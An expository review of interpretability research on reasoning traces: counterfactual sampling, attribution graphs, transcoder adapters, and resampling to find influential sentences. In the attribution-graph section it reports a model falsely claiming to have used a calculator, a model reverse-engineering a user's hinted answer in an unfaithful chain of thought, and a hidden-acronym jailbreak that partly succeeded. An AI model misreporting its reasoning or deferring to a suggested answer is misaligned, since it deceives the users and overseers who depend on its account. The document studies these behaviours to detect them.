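A user may want to know whether feature f changed what the model wrote in a particular trace. One approach is to rerun the model with f altered, using the same random numbers that were used to sample the original trace. An average over rollouts, or the gradient of that average, is not enough to determine f's effect on a single trace.

This requires a sampler in which luck is separate from probability. The Gumbel-max method gives each token i in the vocabulary a random number g_i = −ln(−ln u_i), where u_i is uniform between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the largest total

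z_i / T + g_i

where z_i is again the token's logit and T the temperature. This reproduces the usual sampling probabilities exactly. Once the random numbers for every position are fixed, the whole text follows from the network's computations. Researchers can change a feature, keep the numbers and generate again.

In 20% of the possible draws, the model writes "Wait" whether f is on or off. In 50%, it writes "Wait" with f on and "So" with f off. In the remaining 30%, it writes "So" either way. If the model wrote "Wait" with f on, the chance that it would have written "So" with f off is therefore 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%.

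That answer depends on the sampler. If we draw fresh random numbers for the second run, the chance is 80%. We could also design a sampler that makes it 100%. All three samplers produce "Wait" 70% of the time with f on and 20% with f off, so no amount of data on those frequencies can distinguish them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this point more generally and defends the Gumbel version mainly by citing its precedents in the study of human choice.

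Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, prefer it for its stability. If a change makes the original token relatively more likely, the new run will not switch to a different one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always increases the counterfactual probability of the token the model originally wrote. In the example, a model that wrote "Wait" with f on would write it again without f 29% of the time, rather than 20%. This is reasonable if the aim is to stay close to the original trace, but the increase comes from the choice of method and is not a finding about the model. Chatzi and colleagues accept that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

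Their version saves the state of the random-number generator at each step, so replaying adds almost no overhead to generating the text. They edit the text rather than the network. In a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve. The next part stayed almost the same, but then the plot diverged, and Maeve was reunited with a lost love, whereas Lyra had ended up alone. Across 4,000 edited responses from two models, reusing the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

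Ravfogel and colleagues apply the method to changes inside the network, which makes their work more relevant to features. They can also start from a text whose random numbers were not saved. The text limits what those numbers could have been, because each token in it must have had the largest total at its position. Their algorithm draws numbers within these limits and reuses them in the altered model. Different draws can produce different counterfactual texts, so the result is a distribution over texts.

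Ravfogel and colleagues tested steering, fact editing and instruction tuning on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, using 500 Wikipedia openings unrelated to the changes and continuations of up to 25 tokens. Even the most precise technique, editing a single fact, changed the text by about 10% to 15%, measured by edit distance. When they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, other details in sentences about the museum changed too, and 45.4% of the counterfactual versions still placed it in Paris. They attribute part of the drift to small differences in token choice, which accumulate as the model writes.

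This is a serious problem for long traces. Each random number is tied to a position, so if the new text has one extra word, the numbers originally used to sample a verb may now be used to sample the noun before it. After a few hundred tokens, the new trace may be little closer to the original than a fresh rollout.

Shared draws can also make averages more precise, because some of the randomness cancels when researchers subtract one run from the other. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that shared draws can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks. In the "Wait"/"So" example, suppose the randomness stays shared when both runs choose the same word but becomes independent when they choose different words. The variance of the difference then falls from 0.455 to 0.26 per pair of rollouts, so 57 pairs with shared draws give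 about the same precision as 100 without them. The reduction would be smaller if later words also diverged.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a feature and regenerate | How much does this change affect the average outcome? | A new set of rollouts for each feature | Falls with the number of rollouts and has a fixed upper limit |
| Integrated policy gradient | How does the average outcome respond as all components change gradually? | Rollouts and gradients at each point on the path, shared by all features | Tends to grow with the length of the trace |
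| Replay the random draws | How might this particular trace have gone? | One replay for each trace and feature, or several if the draws are unknown | Low while the texts stay close, but similar to fresh sampling once they diverge |

For a handful of features, ordinary rollouts are the best choice, with shared random draws where the software allows them. The policy gradient would be most useful for searching through thousands of features, but it has yet to pass a basic test. Rhyming couplets would be a good first test because the rhyme came only about eight tokens after the line break in Ma and Rui's experiments. The gradient should be much less noisy over that distance than in a long trace, and researchers could check its estimates against rollouts.

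## Attribution graphs drawn at single tokens inside a reasoning trace

Researchers have drawn attribution graphs inside chains of thought, but these graphs don't follow a feature's influence through the text. They can show whether the model performed the calculation it describes in a written step, and researchers have used them to give a fairly simple account of why one reasoning model keeps writing "Wait".

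### Real and invented calculations

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku's chain of thought was faithful on three arithmetic problems.

In the first example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph for the result led back to features for the square root of 64, so the written step matched a calculation inside the network.

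In the second, Haiku had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making claims without caring whether they are true. The graph is weaker evidence here than for the square root, because the model could have done a calculation that the graph doesn't show. For example, Haiku may have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be near 1 or −1.

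In the third, Haiku was given the same cosine, which the problem then multiplies by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the whole problem by hand and gotten 4. In the graph, features for the hinted 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing by 5, which led to 0.8. Haiku gave 0.8 as the cosine, having worked backwards from the user's answer. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader would not suspect 0.8 from the number alone.

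Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited each group of features in the backwards calculation, which made the groups further along less active and moved the model's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the hint. In the cosine problem, Haiku's chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always found that the root of 64 is 8 and finished with the right answer.

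The graph for 0.8 may leave out part of the hint's influence. The "5" features got some of their input from the prompt and some from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which Haiku had written. The graph treats that phrase as fixed input, so it wouldn't show whether the hint made Haiku more likely to set out the solution that way. Similarly, the graph for the guessed cosine can't show why Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. Changing the hint captures such effects because Haiku then writes a new chain of thought, but this measures the hint's total effect without showing which features carried it.

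The graphs also don't show why Haiku attended to the hint, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues add that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. An auditor would often have no such guess, particularly since a hint can affect an answer without being mentioned in the trace.

Another case in the same paper comes closer to following a cause through the model's own words, although it involves no chain of thought. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply, and then refused at the start of its next sentence. Graphs for the words "make a bomb" in its reply led back mostly to copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusing. The graph for "However", which opened the refusal, led back to features for bomb-making requests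 that were active on the words "make a bomb" in the reply. The graphs suggest that Haiku did not connect the bomb with the request for instructions until it had written both in one phrase.

This amounts to joining two graphs by hand across generated text. To support the link, Lindsey and colleagues activated one of the bomb-making features earlier, on the decoded word, at ten times the strength it later reached. This could make Haiku refuse immediately, but only when they let attention patterns change. The result is good evidence that the feature can trigger a refusal. Because the activation was unusually strong, however, it doesn't show how much the feature contributed in the original reply.

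Reading a graph this way takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers. It says that both the method and the way researchers interpret its output must improve before the method can handle chains of thought thousands of words long.

### Explaining only what reasoning training changed

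One way to handle longer texts is to explain less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from which DeepSeek made it by training on 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek R1. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP. A transcoder adapter supplies only the difference between the two models' MLPs, so that at each layer

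MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_reasoning(x)

where x is the MLP's input and T is the adapter. Each of the 28 layers has an adapter with 8,192 features. The replacement model combines the reasoning model's attention layers and embeddings with the base model's MLPs and the adapters. Only the adapters learn during training, from 50,000 reasoning traces by another model, QwQ-32B.

Describing the difference takes far fewer active features than describing the full computation. The study's five sets of adapters average between 0.1 and 10 active features per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. The graphs use a set that averages 1.4, so a text of 1,100 tokens has about 43,000 active features across all layers, compared with more than 600,000 at 20 per layer. However, the graphs don't explain what the base model's MLPs compute. In these graphs, the MLPs only carry influence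 from one node to another.

The adapters are trained so that the replacement model gives the same next-token probabilities as the reasoning model, its residual stream stays close to the reasoning model's at every layer, and the two models' layers are interchangeable. The bridging loss trains for this interchangeability, and a penalty keeps the adapters' features sparse.

Without it, adapters in different layers could learn to correct each other's errors. The final prediction might then be right even though no adapter matched the computation it was supposed to explain. To prevent this, the researchers run one model up to some layer ℓ, pass its residual stream to the remaining layers of the other, and compare the resulting prediction with the reasoning model's. With h_ℓ for the reasoning model's residual stream after layer ℓ and ĥ_ℓ for the replacement model's, the loss is

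Σ_ℓ [ KL(y, O_ℓ(ĥ_ℓ)) + KL(y, R_ℓ(h_ℓ)) ]

Here y is the reasoning model's prediction, and O_ℓ and R_ℓ are the layers after ℓ in the reasoning model and the replacement model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Computing every term would take a lot of compute, so each training step uses one randomly chosen layer. With adapters trained without this loss, the residual streams still matched closely, but mixtures of the two models predicted the next token less accurately.

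With the adapters, the most likely token differs from the reasoning model's at 13.6% of positions for the sparsest set and 9.2% for the densest. The rate is 39.2% for the base model and 28.5% for a model that combines the base model's MLPs with the reasoning model's attention and embeddings. Fully retraining the MLPs got the rate no lower than 8.5%, so sparsity accounts for little of the densest set's remaining error.

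### A replacement model that writes its own traces

A replacement model that matches predictions on existing text may still fail to write a long trace itself, because each mistake becomes part of its input. The researchers tested this on competition mathematics problems (MATH500, AMC23 and AIME25) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The replacement models wrote responses about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to 13,000 on AIME25. They typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning model had gained over the base model. Without the adapters, the combined model wrote only about 1,200 tokens per response and showed little sign of reasoning.

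The replacement models lapse into repetition more often than the reasoning model. With the adapters used for the graphs, 8.3% of responses became repetitive, rising to 17.7% on AIME25, compared with an average of 0.2% for the reasoning model. The researchers cut off each of these responses where the repetition began and checked the remaining text for an answer, so the accuracy figures include some broken traces.

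Even so, this is an advance for tracing effects through text. The corrections in a local replacement model are computed for one text, so they no longer apply if a researcher removes a feature and lets the text change. A replacement model that can write thousands of coherent tokens doesn't need these corrections. Researchers can have it write a trace, draw a graph with no error nodes for one token, remove the features that the graph identifies, and let the same model write again. The graph shows the features' effect on that one token, and the new rollouts include their effect through the text.

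But the graph then explains the replacement model's behaviour. At the error rates above, the two models' most likely tokens would differ 100 to 150 times in 1,100 tokens, so the reasoning model would soon produce a different trace. Researchers therefore also have to check their findings on the reasoning model.

### What leads to "Wait"

The main example in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* is a 2025 AIME problem, which asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. These numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7, and the only solutions are 21 and 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model had correctly written that the sum is 70, and the most likely next token was "Wait".

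In the graph for that token, the largest contributions came from features that directly promote words such as "Wait". The researchers call these hesitation output features. Few other adapter features fed into them, and those that did were mostly template features, which are active only on the formatting tokens that mark the system prompt and the user's message. The rest of the hesitation features' input came from the text's tokens through the base model's computation.

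The graph had no meaningful contribution from "70" and no features for checking a result or expressing doubt. Graphs for "Wait" elsewhere looked similar, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model. These graphs provide no evidence that the model produced "Wait" because it had detected a possible mistake, but they can't rule that out. The base model's MLPs might detect a problem without any adapter feature representing it, and "70" might influence the choice of "Wait" by changing where attention heads attend.

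Earlier words of the same kind in the trace also had some influence on "Wait". This looks like induction, a common mechanism by which language models continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. The graph treats those earlier words as fixed inputs, so it omits a large part of what the hesitation features may do. If these features cause the model to write "Wait" once, that word could make another "Wait" more likely hundreds of tokens later, when the features might contribute less directly.

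To test how the features affect whole responses, the researchers first identified both groups by fixed rules. They classed a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promotes most, and as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest examples were at the same formatting position. They found 4,812 hesitation output features and 811 template features, together about 2.4% of all adapter features.

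With all adapter features in place, the model wrote "wait" 5.5 times per 1,000 tokens. Removing the hesitation output features reduced this to 1.5, and removing the template features as well reduced it to 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that the first drop is unsurprising, because they had chosen the hesitation output features for promoting words like "wait". More interestingly, removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500.

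They then added features to the combined model without adapters, which almost never writes "wait". The template features alone raised the rate to 0.2 per 1,000 tokens, and the hesitation output features alone raised it to 1.5. Both together raised it to 8.2, more than the full set of adapters produces, so the two groups interact, as expected from the graph. Adding or removing as many as 50,000 random features had smaller effects than changing these 5,623.

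Removing both groups shortened responses by more than half across the four benchmarks without reducing accuracy on MATH500, AMC23 or GPQA Diamond. On AIME25, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. The model answered each of that benchmark's 30 questions ten times. If we treat all 300 answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so the fall could be due to chance. Chance variation would also make a loss of a point or two on the other benchmarks hard to detect.

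Suppressing the features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. The researchers used half strength for this test because full strength made the model incoherent. Since suppression had a similar effect in both models, the result is unlikely to be only an artifact of the adapters.

These rollouts measure the features' total effect, including any effect of an early "Wait" on later uses of the word. The features could matter to individual answers even if the average is unchanged, because "Wait" could make some answers correct and about as many others wrong. For the trace that reached 70, only rollouts from that point, with and without "Wait", could show whether the word made a difference.

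### Looking for wrong steps in the shape of a graph

Both studies relied on people to interpret the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* instead turns each graph into a list of measurements and trains a classifier on them to detect wrong reasoning steps, a method it calls circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). CRV draws one graph for every step in a trace, whereas *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* builds graphs for selected sentences.

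The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes out its steps when asked but is not a reasoning model. They chose it because a reasoning model's searching and backtracking could obscure the computation behind a single step. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active at once. For each step, they drew a graph at the last token and kept the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output.

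Some of the measurements describe the whole graph, such as the number of active features and how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others describe the features, such as how active and influential they are and which layers they are in. The rest describe the connections, such as how dense they are and how short the paths are from input to output. The classifier, a large set of small decision trees, uses all of these measurements to score how likely a step is to be wrong.

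The researchers tested CRV on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. For the first two, they kept a step only if a program and a larger language model agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 50% is no better than chance.

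| Dataset | Steps | Share of steps that are wrong | CRV | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The best alternatives to CRV were scores computed from the model's output logits. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden activations did only slightly better than chance. CRV's advantage on arithmetic is large, but the result for logical expressions is based on few errors, because a test set of one-fifth of the data would contain only about 50 wrong steps.

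A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of steps are wrong, so about 97% of its warnings would be mistaken. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The researchers don't propose CRV as a practical checker, since it needs orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives.

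They interpret the results as evidence that wrong steps leave a "structural fingerprint" in the graph. On arithmetic, though, the measurements of connections mattered least. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the measurements of features lowered it to 88.3%. Much of the signal may therefore come from how active features are and how much influence they have, rather than from how they are connected.

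The signal also depends heavily on the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best alternative, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on logical expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three datasets restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K to about its original level, but logical expressions reached only 65.2%. CRV seems to learn what errors look like in each kind of problem, and would probably need new examples for each new kind.

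### The position of the graph and the spread of an error

CRV builds its graph at the last token of a step, so any error in the step is already in the text. The graph explains the model's prediction of the token after the step, not its earlier choice of a wrong number or operation, which the graph treats as part of the input. The researchers suggest that the traces of a faulty computation are clearest once the step is complete. CRV may also partly detect how the model responds to its own mistake in the text.

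They also tried drawing the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the error. The AUROC fell to 68.7% for logical expressions and 86.0% for arithmetic, but stayed at about 70% for GSM8K. So the model's state contains some information that predicts an error before the model writes it, though for the two synthetic datasets much of the signal appears only once the step is written. Neither position targets the exact token where the model goes wrong, and a graph drawn at that token might reveal more about the cause.

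Two interventions addressed the causes of errors. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 to get 98, before adding the last 7. CRV flagged the multiplication as wrong, and its graph contained a highly active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers reran the model to that point and set the feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another problem, they corrected a mistake involving a minus sign by strengthening a multiplication feature.

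The model continued writing after each change, so both tests include the feature's indirect effect through the text the model then wrote. The tests show that the features can change how the model continues. They are weaker evidence that CRV's measurements identify the causes of errors, because suppressing a multiplication feature could plausibly stop a model from multiplying whether or not a classifier had flagged the step. The researchers present these cases as a proof of concept, not a general way to repair reasoning.

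In the original trace, the model wrote 98 and then 98 + 7 = 105, which correctly adds 7 to a wrong number. People who checked the labels often disagreed about steps like this, so the researchers discarded every step after the first mistake in each trace. That made the labels clearer but removed the steps in which an early error affects the answer through the text.

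## Resampling to find which sentences change the answer

Rollouts can measure the total effect of a written step, just as they can for a feature. Researchers cut the trace at the step, let the model finish it many times with the step included and many times with other text in its place, and compare the final answers. This method, called resampling, doesn't require access to the network's activations. It can show which parts of a trace affect the answer, but not which features produced those parts.

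### Why researchers work with sentences

Bogdan and colleagues divide traces into sentences. Their traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence, so testing every token would take about 29 times as many rollouts. A single token also rarely expresses a complete step. If replacing a whole paragraph changed the answer, we wouldn't know which part was responsible, because a paragraph may contain a plan, a calculation and a doubt.

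A sentence often makes one claim, as Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about the research. It also often matches a step that a language model picks out when asked to divide a trace into steps. They call sentences a reasonable starting point and think someone may find a better way to divide a trace.

### Three measures of importance

An older approach interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. To measure a sentence's forced-answer importance, Bogdan and colleagues stop the trace just before the sentence, add a phrase that leads straight to the final answer, and record the model's answer. They repeat this 100 times, do the same just after the sentence, and measure how much the two answer distributions differ.

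Forcing an answer right after a sentence can understate that sentence's effect, because the model may need time to use it. Suppose sentence 10 sets out a plan and sentence 40 carries out the decisive calculation. The model still can't answer right after sentence 10, so the plan scores about zero and the effect is attributed to the calculation, even if the model always does that calculation once it has the plan. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore separates whether a model can answer correctly when asked from whether it has committed to an answer. It also discards forced answers in which the model goes on calculating, because these don't show that it already had the answer.

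Resampling importance lets the model finish. Let S be the original sentence and T the sentence the model writes when it resumes from just before S. One set of rollouts keeps S and the other begins with a fresh T. With A for the final answer,

resampling importance = D_KL[ p(A | T) ‖ p(A | S) ]

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

However, the model often writes much the same sentence again, and those rollouts reveal little about what would happen without it. Counterfactual importance therefore uses only the rollouts in which T differs in meaning from S:

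counterfactual importance = D_KL[ p(A | T, T ≉ S) ‖ p(A | S) ]

The earlier "Wait"/"So" example shows how much this filter matters. Treat the two words as alternative sentences and leave feature f on. The answer is right 80% of the time after "Wait" and 30% of the time after "So". If all wrong answers are the same, the counterfactual importance of "Wait" is

0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) = −0.29 + 0.88 ≈ 0.58

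The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.53, so the order matters a little.

Without the filter, 70% of the fresh rollouts would begin with "Wait" again. The share of right answers among them all would be 65%, and its divergence from 80% would be only about 0.06 nats. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling importance may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat. By this arithmetic, it would underestimate their importance, because rollouts that repeat the sentence make the two distributions more similar.

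Both measures count any change in the answers, so a high score doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. A sentence can score highly by moving the model from one wrong answer to another. Bogdan and colleagues also plot the share of right answers at each sentence, which shows whether accuracy rose or fell.

The method uses a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity between their lists is below 0.8. This is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements pass the filter. The test is rough because an embedding model could rate "5 × 4 = 20" and "5 × 4 = 25" as very similar, and the filter would then remove a replacement that might well change the answer.

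The filter also leaves less data. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements pass. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts on each side, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 nats on average through chance alone. With ten replacements it would score about 0.055. (If an answer appears after the replacements but never after the original, the formula gives infinity, so the counts need some smoothing.)

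### Twenty traces and eight types of sentence

Bogdan and colleagues applied these measures to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each chosen problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect trace. They then generated 100 rollouts from the start of every sentence. Rollouts from the start of the next sentence all include the current one, so they also serve as its comparison set, and each sentence needs only one new batch.

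The choice of problems favours the method, because no single sentence is likely to change the answer to a problem that the model always solves. The researchers also left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer, which they defined as more than 98% of rollouts giving the same one.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, sorted the sentences into eight types. Most of these examples come from a trace about a base-16 number:

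| Type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates the question | "Okay, so I have this problem" |
| Plan generation | Chooses what to do next | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, a formula or a detail of the problem | "I know that 2^18 = 262,144" |
| Active computation | Calculates or does algebra | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
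| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt or turns back | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | States the answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

Calculation is the most common type, at 33% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval at 20%, planning at 16% and uncertainty management at 14%.

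Calculations changed the answers most under forced answering, but sentences about planning and managing uncertainty scored higher on counterfactual importance than those that calculated or retrieved facts. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that sentences that organise the reasoning influence it more than those that carry it out. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

I think this conclusion is plausible for these traces, but the averages don't establish it alone.

 

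Position probably accounts for part of the difference, because a late sentence has less text left to influence. Problem setup comes early and scores fairly high, while self-checking and final answers come late and score low. Calculations are also hard to measure because the model usually rewrites them in much the same way, so few replacements pass the filter. A wrong calculation could ruin an answer but seldom appear among the rollouts.

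### The base-16 problem

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model multiplied five by four and got 20. But the first 6 contributes only three digits, 110, because leading zeros don't count, so the right answer is 19.

From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of rollouts that reached the correct answer, 19 bits, fell steadily as the model reasoned toward 20. Sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666", proposes converting the number to decimal. The share of correct answers then rose sharply, and no other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance than sentence 13.

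The model then converted the number to decimal and got 419,430. This lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so at sentence 41 the model wrote that the number needs 19 bits. It noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, checked both conversions and, at sentence 66, suggested that leading zeros don't count. It was still unsure a few sentences later, but from sentence 74 onwards every rollout ended in the right answer.

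Forced answering misses the change of approach at sentence 13, when the trace contained a new plan but no new result. An attribution graph for "19" at sentence 41 would probably miss it too, because the graph would treat sentence 13 as fixed input.

Bogdan and Macar overstate the effect of sentence 13 when they write that it determines the content of everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place, and two of them also led to the right answer. One of those two also proposed converting to decimal, so the filter should exclude it, but the other proposed only to convert the number "step by step". The three that failed included an attempt to convert the first few digits straight to binary.

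### Links from one sentence to another

The same rollouts can show how a sentence affects a particular later sentence. For an earlier sentence S_i and a later one S_j, sentence-to-sentence importance is

P(a sentence like S_j appears | S_i kept) − P(a sentence like S_j appears | S_i replaced)

where the replacement must again differ in meaning. The software looks through each rollout for the sentence closest to S_j and counts it as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.8. A positive value means that S_i makes S_j more likely, and a negative value means that S_i makes it less likely.

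In another problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights and concluded that the difference was 89. The sentence stating this difference raised the probability of a later one, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. This second sentence raised the probability of each of five later sentences that recheck the work, by between 0.25 and 0.32. The earlier step of adding up the fours lowered the probability of one of those checks by 0.22.

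The model had counted 48 page numbers ending in 4, but there are 49, so the right answer is 90. The trace still ended in a wrong answer, so a sentence can strongly affect what the model writes next without improving the answer.

Small values are less reliable. With 100 rollouts on each side, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.07, and it can be larger after the filter removes some rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues also interpret links of 0.06 to 0.12 in this trace, but these could be noise. A trace of 144 sentences has more than 10,000 pairs, so some will show such values by chance.

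### What resampling costs

Sampling 100 rollouts from each of the 144 sentences in an average trace produces 14,400 rollouts. If the continuations average half the length of the trace, or 2,104 tokens, the total is about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,200 times the length of the trace. Doing this for all 20 traces would take about 600 million tokens, and sampling 100 rollouts from every token of a single trace would take nearly 900 million.

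Using fewer rollouts makes the results noisier, and Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Forking Fast*. They resampled answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 1.77 billion tokens in all. Repeated estimates differed by almost exactly the amount expected from random sampling. The noise fell with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many.

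With 1,000 samples per position, the distribution of answers changed smoothly through most of a text and jumped at a few points. Samples from neighbouring positions between jumps mostly measure the same thing, so combining them could reduce the number of rollouts needed. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues locate the jumps statistically, then average over nearby positions without averaging across a jump. For the reasoning model, this had the same effect as taking about 4.9 times as many samples when they had 5 per position, and 3.1 times as many when they had 30.

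With 100 samples, the gain was only 1.1-fold, so smoothing would add little to rollouts at the scale Bogdan and colleagues used. Smoothing was also slightly worse than the raw data at the largest jumps, which researchers most want to find. The tests covered continuations of at most 1,536 tokens. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

### What single tokens reveal

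Researchers studied tokens before sentences. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that texts contain forking tokens, where choosing another likely token would lead to a very different outcome. The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. The model first wrote an answer, always choosing the most likely token. At each position, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from every candidate token with a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the resulting answers by the probability of each token and used a statistical test to find where the distribution of answers changed abruptly. Each text took about a million tokens to analyse.

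The experiment covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The share of texts with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for tracking coin flips to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was 27% for school-level word problems and 43% for MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the model wrote a name, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then it wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. A sentence-level analysis could flag this sentence as important, but it wouldn't show that the answer was still unsettled halfway through the sentence and that the name "Mia" changed it.

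In a physics question, the model's own equation gave 8.9, but the model gave a 54% probability to starting the result with 9 and 29% to starting it with 8. In a word problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Few readers would identify either choice as a step in the reasoning.

Informal examples from a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, show similar jumps. At one point in an anatomy question, the model had a 14% chance of writing "anterior". After it wrote the phrase beginning with that word, the share of right answers rose from about 30% to about 80%. The examples are hand-picked and use only 20 rollouts per token, but they show that sampling an unlikely token can greatly change the chance of a right answer.

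Most uncertain tokens probably matter much less. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 500 points at which Qwen3-1.7B's next token was especially uncertain. They ran 128 rollouts for every candidate with a probability of at least 1%. The success rates of the best and worst candidates at a point differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points in only a tenth of cases.

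Even these gaps include a lot of noise. With about five candidates per point, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 percentage points if every candidate had a 50% success rate, or about 6 if every candidate had a 90% success rate. But a simple predictor that used the model's activations ranked candidates better than chance on problems it wasn't trained on, so some of the differences are real.

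A model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for rollouts. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that models are often unsure where the options mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which uses a model's confidence to choose where to branch, reports that 83% of its branching points on one set of competition problems fell inside or just after a key step. Confidence could therefore help narrow down the places worth testing, but only rollouts can show whether the choice there changes the answer.

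### Whether a jump is a breakthrough

Many studies give each continuation a fixed number of tokens, so the success rate may jump simply because the remaining work has become short enough to fit. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how such a jump can be mistaken for the moment when the model solved the problem.

Bulut compared continuations of a trace with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens, using two small models on 89 MATH problems, for 178 cases in total. Only one case showed a breakthrough, meaning that the text so far gave the model a large advantage that a fresh attempt couldn't match under the study's rules. That count may understate how common breakthroughs are, because the continuations never reached the required success rate in 84 cases and reached it almost at once in another 43. A breakthrough could have shown up partway through in only the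 remaining 51.

Continuing the trace worked better than starting again in all nine comparisons with exactly matched budgets. The earlier text mostly saved tokens, since a longer fresh attempt usually did as well.

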